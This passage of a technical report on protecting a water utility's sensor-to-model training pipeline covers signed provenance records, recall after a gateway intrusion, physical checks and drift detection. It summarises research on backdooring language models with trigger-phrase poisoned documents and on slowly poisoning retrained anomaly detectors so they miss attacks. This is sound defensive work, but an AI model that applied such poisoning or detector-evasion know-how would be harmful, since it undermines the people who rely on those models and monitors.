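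Plant systems should not depend on the cloud's policy service. If they use a local one, they can store its recent decisions and keep applying them for, say, 24 hours. However, a contractor might then keep access for a day after the utility withdraws it.

Wrong labels are harder to notice than an outage. A label that is too strict removes good data, and one that is too lax lets in bad data while every access check passes. The NSA's advanced stage includes software that finds and quarantines mislabeled sensitive data. Such tools typically search for key terms or known patterns, which works for social security numbers but not for a wrongly approved file of vibration readings, because it looks like any other.

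Labels also have to pass from raw data to features. If a one-minute batch fails its signature check, it would be better for the feature-building job to leave that minute out of the hourly average and record how many minutes the average covers than to mark the whole average as "held". Suppose one batch in 100 fails at random. The chance that at least one of an hour's 60 batches fails is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, so holding every affected average would make nearly half of them unusable. The job could instead hold only averages that cover fewer than, say, 54 minutes.

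Emergency access works differently in the plant than it does for training data. CISA recommends that plants write down their emergency procedures in advance, and warns that staff will set up unofficial workarounds if temporary access doesn't arrive quickly. Changes to zero-trust policies should go through the plant's normal change process, with engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews and a full backup before and after. That process may take weeks, so an operator locked out by a faulty rule needs the emergency account in the meantime.

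Retraining is almost never an emergency, so the emergency account should have none of the four rights over training data. An operator may still use it to change settings or edit the historian during an accident. The export program can then label all data from that station and period "held" until an engineer has reviewed the session log.

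## Recording the history of data from sensor to model

An engineer who reviews a held file, for instance after someone has used the emergency account, needs to know which readings went into it and which programs changed them. A provenance record is a tamper-evident account of where data came from and what people and programs did to it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend recording the time, people, programs and systems involved at each stage, along with context such as sensor calibration data and data-cleaning scripts. Standard machine-readable formats were unfinished when they wrote, so a utility that starts keeping records now may have to convert them later.

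The record for the pump pipeline has five parts: a signed raw batch, a signed statement for each transformation, a list of the files in each training dataset, the result of an admission check, and a statement that links the dataset to the finished model. Each part contains hashes of the parts it depends on, so an engineer can trace a model back to the gateways or a gateway forward to the models.

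### Proving one reading with 13 hashes

The station gateway already signs each one-minute batch. If it hashes the batch as a single block, anyone who wants to check one reading needs all 96 kilobytes. Signing every reading separately would avoid this, but a 64-byte signature on each 16-byte reading would add about 11 gigabytes to the utility's 2.8 gigabytes of daily data.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids the problem with one signature per batch. The gateway computes a 32-byte hash of each of the 6,000 readings. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 3,000. It repeats this step until one hash, called the root, remains after 13 rounds. If a row has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. The gateway signs the root together with the time and batch number.

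To prove that one reading belongs to the batch, the utility supplies the reading and the other hash from its pair in each round, which is at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. A verifier hashes the reading, combines the result with the first supplied hash, and hashes the pair, then combines and hashes again with each remaining hash. If the last result matches the signed root, the reading was in the batch, because any change to the reading would have changed every hash above it, including the root.

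In a warranty dispute, the utility could give the manufacturer of a failed pump one disputed vibration reading and its proof, and keep the other 5,999 readings private. But the proof includes the hash of a neighboring reading. If the manufacturer knows that reading's sensor and time, and the sensor can report only a few thousand values, the manufacturer can find the reading by hashing each possible value until one matches. The gateway can prevent this by attaching a random number to each reading before hashing it.

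A second tree can combine the roots of a week's 201,600 batches in 18 more rounds. A proof of 31 hashes, just under a kilobyte, then ties any of the week's 1.2 billion readings to a single root. This proof shows that a reading is present but can't show that none are missing, so the gateway has to sign the number of readings in each batch, and the receiver has to check for gaps in the batch numbers.

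### Carrying trust past an average

The gateways' signatures don't cover the hourly averages, because the feature-building job computes those itself.

Resampling, which changes the interval between readings, doesn't always cause this problem. If the job keeps every tenth reading, the utility can still prove each of them with the original tree. If the job instead estimates a value between two readings, it creates a new number. Filling gaps creates the most new numbers. When a gateway fails for six hours, a job that draws a straight line between the readings on either side creates 21,600 values for each sensor and would hide any vibration during that time.

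A transformation statement connects the new values to the old signatures. The statement for station 7's features on one day would contain:

- the roots of the batches that the job used, normally 1,440, and the numbers of any it left out;
- the hash of the job's code, and settings such as the minimum number of minutes per average;
- the hash of the output file with its 2,400 averages, and a count of any filled values;
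- the job's workload identity, the time and the job's signature.

To check the file, an auditor verifies the gateway's signatures on the 1,440 batches and compares their roots with those in the statement. The auditor then checks the job's signature, looks up the code's hash in the approved list, hashes the feature file and compares the result with the output hash.

A gateway's signature remains good evidence even if an attacker later takes over every cloud machine. The transformation statement is weaker evidence because an attacker who controls the job can sign a false one. The utility can test the statement directly by running the same code on the same batches on a separate machine with a different administrator. A week of raw readings is only about 19 gigabytes, so recomputing all 140 feature files would be practical.

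The two runs may give slightly different results even if nobody has interfered. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, note that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode. Even a difference in the last digit would make the hashes differ. The job can avoid this by storing readings as whole numbers of a small unit, such as thousandths of a millimeter per second, adding them exactly and rounding once by a fixed rule.

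Manual repairs need statements too. In their May 2025 sheet on AI data security, the NSA and its partners recommend that the person who changes a dataset sign the revision, and that the changed data be stored as a new entry with the changes documented. If the analyst who corrected station 3's timestamps had done this, the engineer who looked at the folder eight months later would have found the original, the corrected version and the analyst's name.

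The closest published design to this is for text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a hash tree in which each leaf covers a training example, its label and a note of its source, license and preprocessing. Changing an example's recorded source changes the root. A separate manifest records the filters and training settings.

### From the dataset list to the model

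Before each weekly run, the approval service signs a list of the files in the dataset, with the hash and quality status of each. For the week when station 7's certificate expired, the list would show 138 approved files, two held files, and the reason they were held. The list should also include the hash of the maintenance records that show which pumps failed. Otherwise, someone could change what the model learns by editing those records, without altering any readings.

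Pumps fail rarely, so an engineer might want to add a public dataset of bearing failures. The May 2025 sheet's section on the data supply chain covers such outside data. Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace what it points to. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker could gain enough control of one such dataset to poison it for as little as $60. The sheet therefore recommends publishing a hash with each item and discarding any download that doesn't match. The utility's list would also include the hash of the bearing data.

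The training platform then runs the admission check. It should do this itself instead of leaving it to the retraining job, because an intruder who altered the job could remove the check. The platform confirms that:

1. the approval service's signature on the list is valid;
2. each file the job will load matches its hash in the list;
3. each feature file has a transformation statement signed by an approved version of the feature-building job;
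4. the batches in that statement passed their signature and certificate checks;
5. none of the batches is subject to a recall.

The platform has to hash the exact copy that the job will train on. If it hashes the files in storage and the job loads them ten minutes later, an attacker could replace one in between.

The NSA and its partners recommend verifying a database's certificate each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the owner should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. Aborting makes sense for the utility if the list's signature is invalid or an approved file no longer matches its hash, since either suggests that someone has tampered with the archive. A batch that arrived with a bad signature is a smaller problem, so the feature-building job leaves it out and the run goes ahead.

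When training ends, the job signs a final statement containing the hash of the dataset list, the code version, the settings, the random seed and the hash of the finished model. The pump-failure job adjusts the previous week's model using only one week of features, so its statement also needs the hash of that earlier model. The maintenance planner's software can then log the current model's hash beside each estimate it displays.

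### An append-only ledger

An intruder who can rewrite these records can hide an attack. The NSA and its partners therefore call for a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of data changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed. In a simple version, each ledger entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator with full control of the ledger could recompute all the links, so the utility should send the latest hash, only 32 bytes, to its outside auditor every day.

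The sheet accepts that owners sometimes have to delete old material. The utility could delete a raw batch and keep its root. The ledger would stay intact, but nobody could recompute the averages from that batch.

The sheet also recommends signatures that can resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA, one such method that NIST standardized in 2024, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current method. With one signature per batch, this adds about 70 megabytes a day, or 2.5% of the utility's traffic. If the gateways signed each reading separately, it would add more than 400 gigabytes a day.

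Another recommendation is to sign a dataset when it is taken in for AI use. At the utility, the cloud receiving service would sign each batch when accepting it, but that signature would not reveal changes made earlier in the historian or the buffer network. Signing at the gateway covers more of the route, though the service's signature is still worth adding because it records when the batch arrived. The recommendation makes more sense for the large public collections that the sheet discusses, such as LAION and Wikipedia, because whoever downloads them has no control over earlier steps.

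### Recalling nine days of readings

On June 22, 2026, investigators tell the utility that an intruder controlled the gateway at station 7 from June 3 through June 11, when a technician reinstalled the gateway's software for another reason. All the signatures from those days are valid.

The utility first searches the ledger for batches signed with that gateway's key during the nine days, which returns 12,960 batches containing about 78 million readings. It then looks for transformation statements with those batches as inputs and finds nine feature files, one for each day. Two dataset lists contain these files, and the training statements show which models used the lists.

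| Training run | Week of the features | Affected feature files | Affected averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 7 | May 31 to June 6 | 4 of 140 | 9,600 (2.9%) |
| June 14 | June 7 to June 13 | 5 of 140 | 12,000 (3.6%) |
| June 21 | June 14 to June 20 | None | None, but the run started from the June 14 model |

The June 21 model is easy to miss because all its own data was collected after the intrusion. It still has to be withdrawn, since it started from a model trained on the suspect readings.

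The utility adds a recall notice for the 12,960 batches to the ledger, and from then on the admission check rejects any dataset that depends on them. The utility keeps the batches because the investigators need them. Engineers go back to the model of May 31 and repeat the three runs in order, leaving out four files from the first, five from the second and none from the third. The planner reviews every inspection postponed since June 7 on the basis of the three withdrawn models.

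The investigators' start date is an estimate, and the intruder may have erased the earliest logs. If the intruder arrived up to three days earlier, the same three models are affected. If the intruder arrived four days earlier, the suspect readings begin on May 30, and the May 31 model that the utility planned to go back to is affected too. If the gateway kept its private key in an ordinary file, the intruder may have copied it, so batches sent after June 11 would also be in doubt.

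The record also can't show whether any readings were false. If some were, the real values are lost unless the controller kept its own log. If a consultant copied station 7's readings out of the pipeline on June 10, the ledger shows this only if the export program also signs statements.

It is also unclear how much the suspect readings changed the estimates. The utility can compare the old models with the retrained ones, but the retrained ones used less data from station 7, which could shift the results even if every reading was genuine. To separate the two effects, it could repeat the runs, leaving out the same number of files from a station that nobody attacked instead.

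### Tracing single examples through training

Chen, Liu and Fayek built FG-Trac, a system that records how a model uses each training example (*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, 2026). It gives each data subject a hashed identifier and logs whether the pipeline used each example for training or testing. It also logs the time and model version of each training event. For models that combine several kinds of input, it can record how much weight each kind received.

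FG-Trac also estimates how much one example affected the model's result for another. During training it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint *c*, it computes the gradient *g* of an example, which is the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. The score for the effect of training example *j* on the result for example *i* is

score(j → i) = Σ g(i, c) · g(j, c)

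where the sum runs over the chosen checkpoints and the dot multiplies the two gradients as vectors. A positive score means that training on *j* also tends to reduce the error on *i*. A negative score means that it tends to increase it. After the June intrusion, such scores could suggest which estimates had depended most on station 7, before anyone retrained the model.

FG-Trac collects its logs into hash trees and puts the roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold jointly. This lets outsiders verify that the logs have not changed since they were recorded. The utility could get much the same assurance by sending the auditor a daily hash.

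Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image classifier and on a model that diagnoses psychiatric conditions from brain scans. The image classifier was correct on 76.4% of test images without FG-Trac and 76.2% with it. Each pass through the training data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, and the ledger grew to about 1.2 gigabytes over 100 passes. They could retrieve the full history of all 60,000 images, and the recomputed roots matched those on the blockchain.

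The brain-scan model's accuracy was also almost unchanged, but with tracing each pass took 2.48 times as long on a dataset of 871 people and 2.93 times as long on one of 582. Since the untraced passes took about half a second or less, tracing added well under a second each time. The ledgers were about 1.1 and 0.48 gigabytes. If each hour at each station counts as one training example, a week at the water utility has 3,360 examples. At the ledger sizes per example in these tests, a weekly run would add roughly 70 megabytes to 4 gigabytes, which is manageable.

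None of the tests used industrial data, and FG-Trac needs a model that exposes gradients. Many models for tables of numbers are collections of decision trees, which don't have gradients of this kind, so a utility with such a model could keep the logs but not the scores. Chen and colleagues also assume that the operator runs the logging honestly. If someone turns it off before a run, there is no record to check, and if FG-Trac records a wrong score, that score will still match the blockchain. They suggest using trusted hardware to address this.

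### Proving which data a vendor used

A utility that trains its own model can show its records to an auditor, but a vendor that trains one pump model on data from 30 utilities can't, because the records would expose each customer's readings to the others. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could help by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor would publish a commitment, which fixes the dataset without disclosing it, and then prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

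*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction, because training is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. It describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first commits to the data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that it is correct. After the June intrusion, an auditor could use this to ask a vendor how many training examples came from the 12,960 recalled batches, without seeing the examples.

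Generating the proofs is still slow. Akgül and colleagues prove each step of adjusting a language model, which takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours, although a small pump model should need less time per step. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a customer can check it in under 200 milliseconds. The method can also enforce quotas on the data, which the utility could adapt to limit any one station's share of the training set. Akgül and colleagues tested the method only on text.

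*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for certifying the outcome of training, and reports certifying a large model in less time than earlier systems needed to certify one training step of a much smaller one. The times for the earlier systems come from their own papers, each of which used its own model and data, and the benchmark inputs for the new system were synthetic numbers.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids proving every step. An authority, such as a hospital, signs the root of a dataset's hash tree. The provider then adjusts a model, calculates how much each layer changed, and proves a mathematical link between those changes and the signed root. The paper reports proving times of 0.84 to 1.45 seconds on a laptop for a language model trained with 800 medical questions. However, its comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds, and the same three timings appear as the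 results of two different experiments, so the speed is uncertain.

The link also looks weak. The proofs show that the provider held a properly signed dataset and did the linking arithmetic correctly, but not that training on that dataset caused the changes in the model. Namazi and colleagues define a forgery as a proof that uses a dataset the authority never signed, which leaves out a vendor who obtains a signed dataset, trains on something else and links the result to the signed one.

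The best match for the pump data is the system that Melissaris and colleagues built for XGBoost, a widely used program that fits many decision trees to tables of numbers. Its proof lets a checker confirm, without repeating the training, that each finished tree is the one that correct training on the committed data would have produced. The method replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, and its accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary XGBoost on breast cancer, credit default and forest cover data. It handles yes-or-no outcomes, which suits a model that predicts whether a pump will fail within a month. However, it leaves out XGBoost's handling of missing values, and plant data often has gaps where a sensor or gateway stopped working.

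## Checking whether authentic readings are true

Engineers can use a provenance record to trace an hourly vibration average back to the gateway at station 7 and prove that nobody changed the readings along the way, but the pump may not have been vibrating as much as those readings indicate.

The gateway also signs readings from sensors that are faulty, miscalibrated or tampered with, and from controllers that an attacker has taken over.

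A compromised controller is the worst case because it can falsify the readings from all 100 of a station's sensors at once and keep them consistent with each other. Vardhan and colleagues report that some controllers install new firmware, the software built into the device, without verifying its source. Weak and default passwords are also common, and controllers often keep so few logs that an attacker's commands leave no record.

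### Evidence that bad data harms models

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) provides the evidence closest to the water utility's case. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues used recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments. They trained 11 detectors on normal operation only, so that each would raise an alarm when the plant behaved differently. They then added records from periods of attack to the training data as if those records were normal, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the clean training set, and tested the detectors on clean data.

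They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of attack records the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the scores for six of the detectors. The lowest is calculated from the largest drop that Ozbek and colleagues report.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data | Attack records missed with clean training data |
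|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder, a neural network for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor, which compares a record with its 20 nearest neighbors | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbors, which measures the distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis, which summarizes the data in a few trends | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
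| Isolation forest, which separates records by random splits | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

Contamination with 1% randomly chosen attack records cut the first three detectors' scores to between 0.34 and 0.44. The last three detectors' scores barely changed, but they were lower to begin with. A utility that chose its detector using only clean data would probably pick one of the first three.

Training data can be contaminated without an attacker. If maintenance staff forget to log a pump failure, the readings from the weeks before the failure enter the training data as readings from a healthy pump.

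The drops may be larger or smaller at other plants. Ozbek and colleagues point out that they used a single dataset and did not test the most damaging attacks possible. For most detectors, they also split the recording at random, second by second, so the attack records they added to the training data could be almost identical to those in the test data. That would make a detector that relies on nearby records do worse in the test than it would against a new attack. Adding small random noise to normal records did little harm, but they tested only one noise level.

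*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent study of data poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the trigger does. The model would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

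The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

This result may not apply to sensor data. The trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so no other document contradicts what the model learns about it. Genuine readings from 19 other stations, however, can contradict falsified vibration readings from station 7. An attacker can type a trigger phrase into a language model at any time, but would have to recreate a trigger pattern in the plant's live readings. Sensor values also have to stay within physical limits, and hourly averaging blurs short patterns.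 Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviors and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that follows in practice. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

The number of affected failures matters as well as the percentage of falsified readings, because failures are rare. Suppose the utility has ten pump failures a year, and someone falsifies one vibration sensor's readings for a month before each of three failures. That affects only about 0.01% of the year's readings but 30% of the failures that the model can learn from.

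### Comparing readings with the physics

The buffer server already rejects values outside a sensor's range. A rate limit also rejects changes that are too fast. A large motor cannot cool by 20 degrees in a second, so a temperature reading that drops that quickly is wrong. Vibration can jump within a second when a part breaks, so its limit has to be much looser. Another check flags readings that change too little. A working vibration sensor always shows some noise, so a value that stays identical to the last digit for ten minutes suggests a stuck sensor.

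Comparing readings from related sensors finds errors that look plausible on their own. If a pump has a vibration sensor at each end and only one reading drifts upward, a loose sensor is at least as likely a cause as a worn bearing. With three sensors measuring the same thing, the utility can use the middle value.

Duplicate sensors are better at exposing faults than attacks. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that duplicates usually have the same location and protection, and often the same supplier, so an attacker who can reach one can reach them all. A different kind of instrument on separate wiring is a better cross-check.

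A physical balance compares readings that have to add up. Suppose a tank at station 7 has a floor area of 200 square meters. The change in its level over a period should be

change in level = (flow in − flow out) × time ÷ area

If 300 cubic meters an hour flow into a tank with a floor area of 200 square meters and 250 flow out, the level should rise by 25 centimeters in an hour. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 10 centimeters, either one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is losing 30 cubic meters an hour, and this check can't show which. The utility also has to ignore gaps within the flow meters' normal error. If each meter is accurate to 2%, that error could reach 11 cubic meters an hour, or 5.5 centimeters of level.

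Pumps have a similar balance. Moving 0.1 cubic meters of water a second against a pressure difference of 5 bar takes 50 kilowatts, and the motor must draw more than that because no pump is perfectly efficient. If the power meter shows 45 kilowatts, the flow, pressure or power reading is wrong. This check is especially useful if the power meter reports through its own gateway, because an attacker who took over the pump's controller could fake consistent flow and pressure readings but could not change the power reading.

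Timing provides another check. When a pump starts, the motor current rises before the flow does. Readings replayed from the day before may show a pump starting at 6:10 when the control center's log has no start command at that time. Operators can also use physical watermarking, which means changing a pump's speed slightly at an unannounced moment and checking that flow, power and vibration respond. It would be more likely than a signature to detect a replay like Stuxnet's, but it disturbs a working process, so the plant's operators would have to agree to it.

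The most general check uses a model to predict each reading from the others, such as a pump's vibration from its speed, flow and temperature. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect.

### Adding up small errors

A simple rule would raise an alarm whenever a residual passes a limit. If the limit is high enough to ignore noise, the rule will miss a sensor that is slightly wrong all the time. The cumulative-sum test catches such errors by adding them up:

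S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + |r_t| − k)

Here r_t is the residual at time t, and the vertical bars denote its absolute value. The allowance k is a little more than the usual size of a residual, so the sum S normally stays near zero. When S passes a threshold h, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

Suppose a vibration sensor at station 7 works loose after the third minute. The allowance is 0.2 millimeters per second and the threshold is 0.5.

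| Minute | Size of residual | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 + 0.10 − 0.20, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 + 0.25 − 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.20, below zero | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 + 0.35 − 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.40 − 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.55, alarm |

No single residual exceeded 0.5, so a limit at that level would have missed the fault. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) runs this kind of test separately on each sensor, and cites earlier work in which such a test constrained an attacker more than a single-value limit did.

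Residuals that average 0.3 trigger an alarm in about six minutes, and residuals that average 0.21 take almost an hour. If the residuals average less than the allowance of 0.2, the sum keeps falling back to zero, and the sensor can stay wrong for years without triggering an alarm.

The utility could lower k, but then ordinary noise would set off the alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold to match a desired rate of false alarms. The calculation assumes a system without faults or attacks, so a utility that tunes the test on its own past readings has to trust them. The utility can also keep separate sums for readings that are too high and readings that are too low. Random noise then mostly cancels out, which makes a small, constant error easier to find.

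### When the reference model learns from the same data

The cumulative-sum test depends on a model's predictions, and utilities have good reason to retrain that model because pumps wear, demand changes with the seasons and technicians replace parts. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier study of two recordings made at different times in one test plant. In that study, the plant had changed enough between recordings to make a detector trained on the older one useless.

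Suppose a sensor's error grows by 0.1 millimeters per second each week. With a fixed reference model, the residual in the third week is about 0.3, and the test raises an alarm within minutes. If the utility retrains the reference model every week on the latest readings, last week's error becomes part of the baseline, so the residual never exceeds about 0.1, which is below the allowance. After ten weeks the sensor is off by 1 millimeter per second, and the test has not raised an alarm.

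Either a slow fault or a deliberate attack can cause this. The first studies of such attacks on industrial detectors appeared in 2020. *Can't Boil This Frog* found neural-network detectors for physical processes more robust to poisoning than models for malware detection or image processing. Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues showed that the attack could work. Their detector was a neural network that learned to reproduce normal readings and raised an alarm when it could not reproduce a new one. The system regularly retrained it on new readings that had not triggered an alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector, and wanted it to accept a false tank level that could make the tank overflow or run dry.

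They simulated seven attacks on tank levels using the SWaT data. When the detector processed only two consecutive readings at a time, their simpler method succeeded in all seven cases, using one to 11 poisoned samples. When it processed 30 readings, the method failed in one case and needed five to 39 samples in the others. In many of their tests, on both artificial and SWaT data, the attacker needed more poisoned data than the detector's original training set contained. A real attacker would have to keep supplying poisoned data without an operator noticing or the plant changing.

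Kravchik and colleagues also tested defenses. Lowering the alarm threshold made many attacks fail, and on the SWaT data they could lower it to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms. Using longer sequences also helped and reduced the detection score by only 2–4%. Two detectors together did better than either alone. In a test with artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples against one detector, five against the other and 62 against both.

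Later work suggests that the problem remains. In a simulation in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), falsified sensor data left the anomaly score almost unchanged but still produced an unstable controller. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) describes a system that automatically collects new data after a drift alert and adjusts its detector to that data. If falsified readings caused the alert, this step would train the detector to accept them.

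The utility can reduce the risk by keeping two reference models, one retrained every week and one left unchanged for a year. The unchanged model will raise more alarms as the plant ages, but a growing gap between the two shows how far the baseline for normal readings has moved, and an engineer can then look for the reason.

### 288 false alarms a day

If the utility checks each of its 2,000 sensors every minute, it makes 2.88 million checks a day. Even an error rate of 0.01% gives 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. If one sensor a week goes wrong, staff will see about 2,000 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably stop reading the alarms.

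One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different checks fail at the same time. This would reduce false alarms to about one every five weeks if the checks' errors were independent, but a pump restart or a lightning storm can make both fail at once.

A better remedy for training data is to judge each sensor once a day on all of that day's readings. The utility can wait that long because the retraining job runs only once a week. At the same error rate, 2,000 checks a day give one false alarm every five days.

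Software can also hold back a suspicious minute of readings without human review. If the false alarms were spread evenly, this would withhold 0.01% of the data. But like value limits that are too tight, an automatic filter will tend to remove the readings from failing pumps.

### Telling drift from attack

Drift and data poisoning can look the same in the data but require opposite responses. If the plant has changed, the utility should retrain the model on the new readings. If someone has falsified the readings, the utility should not retrain on them, because that would help the attacker.

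In their 2025 sheet on AI data security, the NSA and its partners suggest as a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess for a crude attack, but the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues simulated were gradual by design. Drift can also be abrupt, as in the sheet's own first example, a data source that switches from miles to kilometers. At the utility, a gateway that converts to the wrong unit after a repair would have the same effect.

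A more useful check is which readings changed together and whether anything explains the change. Higher summer demand affects flow, pressure and power at many stations, and the physical balances still hold. A worn bearing raises vibration and temperature together at one pump, and a technician can confirm the wear by inspection. If only one sensor's reading changes and its balance fails, the sensor is probably wrong. If several sensors at one station change without a matching entry in the maintenance log, the controller is suspect, particularly if the separately wired power meter disagrees with it.

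The readings alone often can't show whether a sensor is broken or someone has tampered with it. This matters little for the training data, since the readings are wrong either way. But it matters for the rest of the plant, because a tampered sensor means someone got into the station and may have changed other things.

### Quarantine and the reference dataset

The utility should keep its suspicious readings, both as evidence and because some will turn out to be real. The NSA and its partners advise owners to remove suspicious data points before training, and not to store suspicious data when they take in an outside dataset. That advice makes sense for text or images from the internet.

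Quarantine gives these readings the "held" label, which keeps them out of training. A technician can then compare the sensor with a calibrated portable instrument, or the planner can wait for the pump's next inspection. If the bearing is worn, the readings were true, and an engineer signs a new label that releases them. If the sensor was loose, the readings stay out. Held readings also need a review date, or they will pile up in quarantine unreviewed.

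The utility also needs a protected reference dataset of carefully verified readings that it never trains on. The dataset could include readings taken just after calibration and readings from before failures that technicians confirmed by opening the pump. The retraining job should have no permission to change this dataset, and two people should have to approve each addition.

Ozbek and colleagues set every detector's alarm threshold with clean data. They warn that this may be optimistic if the same problem affects the rest of the data, though they did not test it. A poisoned model could pass with a good score if a utility draws its test data from the same altered historian table as its training data.

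A reference dataset becomes outdated and is always small. If it contains 12 confirmed failures, and the old model detects 11 while the new one detects 10, the difference may be due to chance.

### Releasing and withdrawing a model

The NSA and its partners call for verification and validation each time new data enters a model. The utility can run the old and new versions of its weekly pump-failure model on the reference dataset and the latest week of readings. Because there are so few failures, it should compare individual estimates as well as the totals. If the new model lowers a pump's estimated chance of failure from 30% to 5%, and nobody has repaired that pump, an engineer should find out why the estimate fell before the planner sees it.

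Comparing each model only with the previous week's has the same weakness as retraining the reference model every week. Suppose the utility accepts a new model if the share of failures it catches is no more than two percentage points below the previous model's. If that share fell by one point every week, every model would pass, but after 20 weeks it would be 20 points lower. The utility should also compare each new model with a fixed older one, such as the model from the start of the year.

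Neither comparison would find a well-made backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary testing can miss one, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and a reference dataset of genuine readings is unlikely to contain the trigger. The checks on incoming data are the main protection against backdoors.

If a bad model gets through, the utility needs to go back to an earlier one, which it can do only if it has kept that model together with its feature code and settings. The old model may be a few weeks out of date, but that is usually better than a poisoned one. As in the June recall, it has to be a model from before the first bad reading, and if the readings changed slowly, the utility may not know when that was. The utility then has to train a new model from scratch on rechecked data.

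### Whether this is zero trust or data quality

Engineers disagree about whether these checks belong to zero trust. In the narrow view, zero trust is about who may access what. CISA's April guide defines it this way, and a loose vibration sensor is not an access problem. Engineers were testing readings against control charts and physical balances long before anyone talked about zero trust. A definition that covers every kind of error would also be little help to buyers, since vendors could sell almost anything as zero trust.

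*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) offers some support for checking a reading's source separately from its accuracy. Armstrong retrained a language model for three rounds on text it had generated, keeping half of the passages each time. One rule chose passages by how confidently a detector could identify their source, and the other by how predictable a separate model found them. The two rules chose largely different passages, but the resulting models got worse at about the same rate. Armstrong concludes that identifying where data came from and judging whether it is useful for training are separate problems. The test used only five runs for each rule, so it could have missed a modest difference, and it used financial text, so it is weak evidence about equipment readings.

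The broad view rests on another part of the same definition, the assumption that a breach has already happened. If an attacker may already control the controller at station 7, accepting its readings because the gateway's signature is valid would mean trusting them because of their source. CISA's guide gives this view some support. Its chapter on detection covers comparing a system's behavior with a baseline and a specification, and the guide calls process data, along with logs and network data, essential for detecting anomalies. The NSA's sheet quotes a definition of data integrity that includes both where the data came from and whether it conforms to the owner's rules.

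The checks are data quality work, and process engineers have to write them because security staff seldom know how fast a motor can cool. Data-centric zero trust still has to use the results, because an admission check that verifies only the signature will accept anything a compromised controller sends. The results can also inform access decisions. If the physical balance at station 7 fails for three days, the policy engine can treat the gateway as suspect and require a person to approve its data.

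The label matters most for deciding who is responsible. If the security team checks only signatures and the data team deletes odd values as noise, a tampered sensor can go undetected because nobody visits the station. The utility can prevent this by sending every held batch to one list that both teams review, and by authorizing a process engineer to order an inspection.

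## Engineering costs: delay, computing, equipment, downtime and staff

An inspection, which may take a technician half a day, is one of the design's smaller costs. The utility also pays for bandwidth, storage and computing every day, and for fitting the controls to equipment that is already running. The pump pipeline's daily computing costs are small if engineers choose a sensible signing frequency for the gateways, and labor and equipment cost far more.

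### How often to sign

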